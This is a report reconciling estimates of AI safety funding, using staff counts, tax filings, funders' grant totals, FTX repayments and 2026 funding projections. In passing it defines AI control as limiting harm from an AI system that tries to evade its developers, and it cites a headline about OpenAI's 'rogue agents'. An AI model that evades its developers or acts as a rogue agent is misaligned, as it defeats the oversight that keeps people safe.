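The 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time staff includes 620 people in technical research and 489 in policy, advocacy and other work. To use it for nonprofits, an estimator first has to subtract staff at the large AI companies: Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (40), OpenAI (25) and Meta (5). The policy list doesn't count company staff consistently, because it includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

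| | Removed | Staff left |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | – | 1,109 |
| Large AI companies | 110 | 999 |
| Smaller companies, such as Goodfire and Conjecture | 73 | 926 |
| Government bodies | 136 | 790 |
| Apparent errors | 20 | 770 |

The government bodies, which taxpayers fund, include the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. One apparent error is that Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research events, has two entries, one with 10 people and one with 40. The table excludes the smaller one. The other apparent error is an entry of 10 people for CnAISDA, the Chinese network that has no staff of its own.

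The count doesn't include salaries, so the next table assumes an average of $100,000 or $150,000.

| $ million a year | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2.0 | Factor 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,109 staff at $100,000 | 166 | 222 | 433 |
| 770 staff at $100,000 | 116 | 154 | 300 |
| 770 staff at $150,000 | 173 | 231 | 450 |

For the same 770 people, the highest figure is almost four times the lowest. There is good reason to drop Redwood's factor, and doing so narrows the range to between $116 million and $231 million. An estimator could halve the remaining uncertainty by getting a better salary figure from job advertisements and the pay tables in returns.

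The number of staff is uncertain too. The people who compile such lists keep finding groups they had missed. The 2022 version gives fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 version gives more than 100 for the same year. The count for the latest year is therefore probably too low. The lists also omit researchers who work on safety at organizations that don't use the label. The counts for some policy groups are too high because only part of their staff works on AI safety.

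Comparing the count with actual spending exposes a larger problem.

| | Staff in the 2025 count | Spending, $ million | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2025 | 25 | 5.0 | $200,000 |
| METR, 2024 | 31 | 8.2 | $266,000 |
| Redwood Research, 2024 | 10 | 2.9 | $292,000 |
| Center for AI Safety and its action fund, 2024 | 10 | 9.6 | $960,000 |
| FLI's own spending, 2025 | 10 | 19.5 | $1,950,000 |

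The years don't match exactly, and the count may be too low for the last two organizations. But FLI spent heavily on marketing in 2025, and the Center's action fund paid for lobbyists. At $300,000 per person, the method would give $6 million for these two rows instead of $29.1 million. Headcount is a reasonable guide to a research group's costs, but a poor one for an organization that buys advertising, lobbying or large amounts of computing.

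An estimator should use recorded expenses wherever they exist and apply the headcount method only to the remaining groups. University groups are the largest of these, with about 180 of the 770 people. At $200,000 to $300,000 each, they would cost $36 million to $54 million a year. Open Philanthropy's second grant to CHAI comes to about $227,000 a year for each of the ten people listed there, which is within that range. But many university researchers are doctoral students, who cost much less than nonprofit staff, so the lower end is the safer choice.

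## Comparing the result with funders' totals

Estimates of the same money from recipients' filings and from funders' totals should agree once every difference between them is accounted for. Explaining these differences, which accountants call reconciliation, is slow, so it makes sense to try it on one organization before comparing totals for the whole field.

### The Center for AI Safety, payer by payer

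The Center for AI Safety reported revenue of $6.7 million in 2022, $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024. The payers on Grantable's list account for $13.0 million, about half of the $26.3 million total for 2023 and 2024.

Some of the other half is easy to find. Open Philanthropy announced two awards in 2023 that aren't on the list. One is the $1,866,559 exit grant, and the other is $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, which appears in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Cause IQ also shows an undated $909,000 grant, most likely from 2023, from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away.

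| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, two general support grants | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Three sponsors of donor-advised funds | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Five other payers on Grantable's list | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Open Philanthropy awards missing from the list | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Founders Pledge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unmatched | 1.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Revenue the Center reported | 16.1 | 10.2 | 26.3 |

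The match covers 93 percent of revenue for 2023 but only 23 percent for 2024. Some of the unmatched 2024 revenue may have come from the National Philanthropic Trust, another sponsor of donor-advised funds, which Impala names as a major funder of the Center but Grantable does not list. Impala also puts the Center's largest 2024 grant at over $1.9 million, while the largest on Grantable's list for that year is $1.05 million. The larger grant may just be the exit grant, rounded up and dated by the payer's fiscal year. If it is a different grant, it accounts for about a quarter of the unmatched $7.9 million.

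An estimator could also search the IRS's XML files for every return that lists the Center's EIN among its grants. That search would find any American charity or foundation that paid the Center and filed electronically. The rest of the Center's income would be mostly gifts from individuals, plus investment income and any fees, none of which a funder would report.

### Which year the $5.16 million belongs to

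Grantable dates both of Good Ventures' general support grants to 2023, but the foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* covers July 2022 to June 2023. Cause IQ had found both grants by 12 July 2024, less than two weeks after the foundation's next fiscal year ended, so they must come from this return. The $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in November 2022 could therefore have reached the Center in 2022 or 2023.

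The Center's 2022 return seems to settle the question. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* shows contributions of $6,658,500 and no pledges receivable. The year-end cash of $5.9 million is what would remain if every gift had already arrived. The Center was only eight months old, so the November award presumably made up most of the total.

That assumption is probably wrong. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX said in a court filing that FTX had paid the Center $6.5 million between May and September 2022. Those payments and the November award would total $11.7 million, far more than the Center recorded. The FTX payments alone account for all but $158,500 of the recorded amount, so the Center most likely received and recorded the $5.16 million in the first half of 2023. The 2023 figures also fit this explanation, because without that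 grant the unmatched amount for the year would be $6.4 million instead of $1.2 million.

### Payers' names and donor-advised funds

Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving don't appear among the Center's payers, because Good Ventures pays the grants. Good Ventures' name also varies; Impala lists it as "Good Ventures Foundation c/o Apercen Partners LLC". Matching on the foundation's EIN, 46-1008520, avoids the problem.

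Grants from donor-advised funds are harder to trace to a donor. The charity that sponsors the fund legally owns the money, and its tax return lists the recipients but not which donor recommended each grant. The stated purpose of a grant seldom helps. For example, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation described its grants to the Center only as "Sciences".

A grant announcement sometimes reveals the donor behind a foundation's payment. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* records about $1 million from Jaan Tallinn in a 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes most of Tallinn's giving. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the Center $1,050,540 that year. This is probably the same money, in which case adding Tallinn's grant to Grantable's list would count it twice. The similar amounts don't prove this, but the Center could confirm it.

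A grant can also reach a recipient through a university. Georgetown University paid the Center $360,869 in 2024 as a "subaward", meaning part of a grant that Georgetown had received. The money may have originally come from Good Ventures, since it gave $17.9 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

Contributions to the Center's action fund are very hard to trace to their funders. The fund received $3,532,366 in contributions in 2024, but Siviq's copy of the return has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of each contributor's name and amount. If the Center gave some of that money, an estimator should subtract the grant from the Center's spending.

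### Seven reasons the totals disagree

The same problems affect totals for the whole field. The second column compares the funders' total with what recipients spend on their own work in the same year.

| Cause | Effect on the funder-side total | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year awards | Higher in the award year, lower afterwards | Spread each award over its term | Redwood, $36.6 million awarded in 2025 |
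| Reserves | Lower when recipients spend savings, higher when they save | Compare each recipient's income and expenses | MIRI, $5.9 million more spent than donated in 2024 |
| Unlisted donors | Lower | Subtract known grants from contributions | The Center for AI Safety, up to $7.9 million in 2024 |
| Recipients without filings | Higher | Sort the funder's grants by recipient | University research groups |
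| Regrants | Higher if the list includes both funders | Subtract grants from one listed funder to another | Open Philanthropy's gifts to smaller funds |
| Scope | Either | Apply one list of eligible programs to both totals | FLI's work on nuclear weapons |
| Returned grants | Higher if the list keeps them | Remove refunded grants, and remove repayments from expenses | FTX's grants in 2022 |

Several of these causes can affect the same organization and partly cancel out. If a group receives a large multi-year grant while spending its old savings, its spending for the year may be close to the funders' total even though almost none of it came from that grant. Measuring each cause separately is safer, even if the totals look close.

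### Redwood's $36 million grant

Redwood Research works on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it tries to evade its developers. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded it $36,566,000, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so the award would cover more than 12 years at that rate.

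Redwood presumably plans to grow, and the grant's effect on any one year depends on its term. The grant would pay for $12.2 million of work a year over three years, or $7.3 million a year over five. If the term is three years and spending is even, Redwood would have used about $2 million by the end of 2025. A funders' total for 2025 would then include $34.5 million more than Redwood had spent from the grant, and the difference would reverse between 2026 and 2028 as Redwood spent the rest.

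The research nonprofit FAR.AI has the same problem with several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit secured that amount in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET. Together, Redwood and FAR.AI received promises of at least $66 million in a single year. CSET also spends other funders' money, so adding up the grants made by all of FAR.AI's supporters could count some of that money twice.

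### Money that went back to FTX

The FTX Future Fund made roughly $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November. The bankruptcy estate then asked charities to return their grants. According to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, it collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, though many of them worked on causes other than AI safety.

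The two Effective Ventures charities paid back $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX. *Habryka's Quick takes* quotes the Charity Commission's statement that the British charity's share was $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. The British charity's accounts for the year to June 2023 show the repayment as £3,340,021. BERI also returned all its FTX money.

Suppose FTX gave a research group $1 million in 2022, and the group spent $0.6 million of it that year. In 2023 it repaid the full $1 million, using the unspent $0.4 million and $0.6 million from a new donor. A funder-side total that still counted FTX's grant would be $1.6 million over the two years. The group's reported expenses could also total $1.6 million if it recorded the repayment as an expense. But the group spent only $0.6 million on its work. The estimator should keep the 2022 spending and remove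 the repayment from the 2023 expenses.

A repayment might appear among other expenses, as a reduction in contributions, or as a separate change in net assets, so an unusual entry in any of them is worth checking against the notes to the audit. The Center for AI Safety's return for 2022 shows no sign of a possible repayment. It lists only $100,114 in liabilities at the end of the year, although FTX had already filed for bankruptcy. If the Center later repaid FTX and recorded the payment as an expense, its spending in the year of the repayment would look too high.

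The FTX estate is now unlikely to bring new claims against grantees, because its deadline for suing them passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. It could still pursue grantees that it had already sued or that had agreed to extend the deadline, so a few repayments could appear in later returns.

### Ten organizations' spending in 2024

The next table adds up what ten American organizations spent themselves. The figures come from their 2024 returns, except FLI's, which come from its audit.

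| Organization | Own spending, $ million |
|---|---|
| FLI | 10.1 |
| METR | 8.2 |
| Center for AI Safety | 7.2 |
| MIRI | 6.5 |
| ARC, without its grant to METR | 4.5 |
| Redwood Research | 2.9 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2.4 |
| Center for AI Policy | 0.3 |
| AI Futures Project | 0.2 |
| Epoch, its own short-form return only | 0.1 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 42.5 |

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, spent $226,188, according to Siviq. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, spent $301,500, according to Impala. The center's fiscal year starts in June, so its figure doesn't match calendar 2024, but shifting the period by a few months would hardly change the total.

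The sum for these ten organizations is 18 to 37 percent of the estimated cost of the 770 nonprofit and university staff in the 2025 count, which was $116 million to $231 million a year. FLI, METR and the Center for AI Safety with its action fund make up about two thirds of the sum. It leaves out university groups and the British organizations, and almost all of Epoch's work that year was still reported in Rethink Priorities' return.

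A funder-side estimate based mainly on grant databases, last updated in January 2025, puts AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of this and SFF for $13.2 million. The rest comes from the National Science Foundation ($10 million), OpenAI's grants for outside researchers ($9.9 million), FLI ($5 million), the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million), the AI Safety Fund set up by an industry group ($3 million), Manifund ($1.5 million) and others ($1 million).

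Funder-side estimates can also differ greatly from each other. An earlier projection for 2024 came to $189 million. It included $30 million for AI companies' own work and $20 million for a British government taskforce, and it assumed FLI would give away $30 million. FLI's audit shows $7.3 million in grants that year. The later estimate of $5 million for FLI was much closer, and may be right if the other $2.3 million went to other causes.

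### Explaining the difference

The ten organizations' spending is $68.7 million less than the funder-side estimate. The next table starts with their spending and works towards the funders' figure.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Own spending of the ten organizations | 42.5 |
| FLI's own spending | −10.1 |
| MIRI's spending beyond its 2024 contributions | −5.9 |
| Income that six of the ten saved | +6.0 |
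| Five funders that mostly support other recipients | +27.9 |
| FLI's grants | +5.0 |
| Epoch, GovAI, IAPS and BlueDot | +8.4 |
| New York University and the Center for Open Science | +3.8 |
| Unexplained | +33.6 |
| Funder-side estimate | 111.2 |

The two subtractions remove spending that the funders' figure couldn't include. FLI's money came mostly from the Lightcone Foundation, which isn't on the list of funders, and MIRI paid for most of its work from savings and investment income. That leaves at most $26.5 million of the ten organizations' spending that could have come from the listed funders' 2024 grants. The true gap is therefore larger than the difference between the two totals.

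The $6.0 million is income that recipients hadn't yet spent. Half of it is the Center for AI Safety's surplus. ProPublica shows that METR took in $5.4 million more than it spent, but $4.55 million of that was a transfer from ARC, so only $0.85 million counts here. The other four organizations saved $2.2 million between them.

The five funders in the next row are the National Science Foundation, OpenAI, the AI Safety Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. They mostly support university researchers, individuals and small projects. The row excludes $0.5 million that OpenAI's foundation and Manifund paid to the Center for AI Safety, because that money is already counted in the Center's income. Some of FLI's $5 million in grants may also have gone to one of the ten organizations, which would make the explained part slightly too large.

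For Epoch, GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and BlueDot, the table uses spending in place of grants received. These figures are rougher. GovAI's covers 2024 up to the day GovAI left Effective Ventures, BlueDot's covers the year to June 2024, and IAPS's is from 2023. The figures for the last two recipients come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, which shows $2,077,350 to New York University for a benchmark of AI systems' cybersecurity skills and $1,700,000 to the Center for Open Science for a benchmark of their research skills. Neither files a return that would show the spending separately.

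The unexplained amount could be more than $33.6 million, because the table counts the rest of the ten organizations' donations as coming from the listed funders. That is doubtful for the Center for AI Safety. If all of its unmatched $7.9 million came from elsewhere, the unexplained amount would rise to $41.5 million.

The unexplained amount could also be smaller, because the funders' total may count some money twice. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the National Science Foundation's money, and about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2022. Applying the same shares to 2024 would remove about $4.1 million from the funders' total, leaving $29.5 million unexplained. The unexplained amount is probably between about $30 million and $42 million.

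Three large recipients that are not in the sum could account for much of the gap. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures gave $17.9 million to CSET, $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and $10.5 million to the research organization RAND. These grants total $40.2 million, and grants on the same scale in 2024 would fill the whole gap.

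It is less clear whether the funder-side estimate includes grants like these. The same source put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending for 2023 at about $46 million, but Good Ventures paid these three organizations and the Center for AI Safety $49.4 million in the year to June 2023. The estimate must have excluded some of these grants, counted only part of them, or placed them in another year. RAND and Horizon also work on subjects other than AI, so it isn't obvious how much of a general support grant to either one counts as AI safety spending.

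The other likely recipients are university centers, FAR.AI, MATS and Apollo Research. Multi-year awards that recipients had barely begun to spend may also explain part of the difference.

Good Ventures' next two returns would be the best place to continue, since calendar 2024 falls partly in the year to June 2024 and partly in the year to June 2025. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows $377 million in expenses for fiscal 2024 across all causes, so an estimator would have to pick out the AI grants one by one. Open Philanthropy's categories help, but selecting only the AI category would miss some relevant spending. For example, Open Philanthropy lists $318,272 for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains people for technical AI safety work, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

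### What funders expect to give in 2026

Funders' totals have grown quickly since 2024. In mid-2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collected funders' totals for 2025 and their expected totals for 2026. Nine funders have figures for both years.

| $ million | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
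| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot | 16 | 50 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

The expected total is more than three times the 2025 total, but many of the figures are guesses. The bulletin's figure for Longview is twice the growth in the sum on Longview's website during the first half of 2026. Macroscopic's figure comes from a job advertisement, and SFF's is the middle of a planned range of $20 million to $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

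Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure for AI safety looks too high. TNW reports that the funder is on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would use up the other half and leave nothing for animal welfare, biosecurity or its other programs. The 2025 figure looks too low, because it includes only grants that Coefficient Giving has made public.

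Some of the money also appears more than once. Lightcone Commons, a new grant program, got its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, some of whom also give through funders in the table. The bulletin warns about such overlaps but says they are unlikely to change the overall picture much.

The expected $1.78 billion reflects plans for a whole field in 2026, while the $42.5 million covers the costs of only ten organizations in 2024.

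### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion map

The largest total in circulation comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who maps organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and traces their donors. An earlier version of her research found more than $1 billion from a small group of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited the research in November 2025 when arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

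Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 shows a total of $2.879 billion, which combines past grants, transfers between affiliated organizations, recommendations and commitments for 2026. It therefore measures the money connected with a network of donors and organizations, including unspent money. This is useful because a commitment can influence what organizations plan before any cash arrives, and a transfer to an affiliate helps show who controls a large reserve.

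The map's total can't be compared with a yearly spending figure, because it covers many years and can count the same money at several stages. Suppose a donor commits $10 million, an adviser recommends the gift, a foundation moves it to an affiliate, and the affiliate grants it to a laboratory that spends $3 million in the first year. Counting the $10 million at each of the four steps would give $40 million, compared with $3 million of work that year. This is a worst case, and the actual amount of repeated counting depends on the map's individual entries.

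FLI moved $187.6 million to its two related foundations in 2022, and one of them later sent part of its money back. Counting such transfers would add hundreds of millions of dollars to a total, even though they involve no new donations or additional work. Counting commitments could add even more, because the nine funders above expect to give $1.78 billion in 2026 alone.

Dividing the $2.879 billion by the number of years it covers wouldn't give annual spending either, because the 2026 commitments come at the end of the period and may pay for work long after it. An estimator would have to go through the map entry by entry, remove transfers and unpaid commitments, match each recommendation to the payment that followed, and spread the remaining grants over their terms. The result would still measure grants, not spending, so the estimator would also have to account for recipients' reserves and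 unlisted donors.
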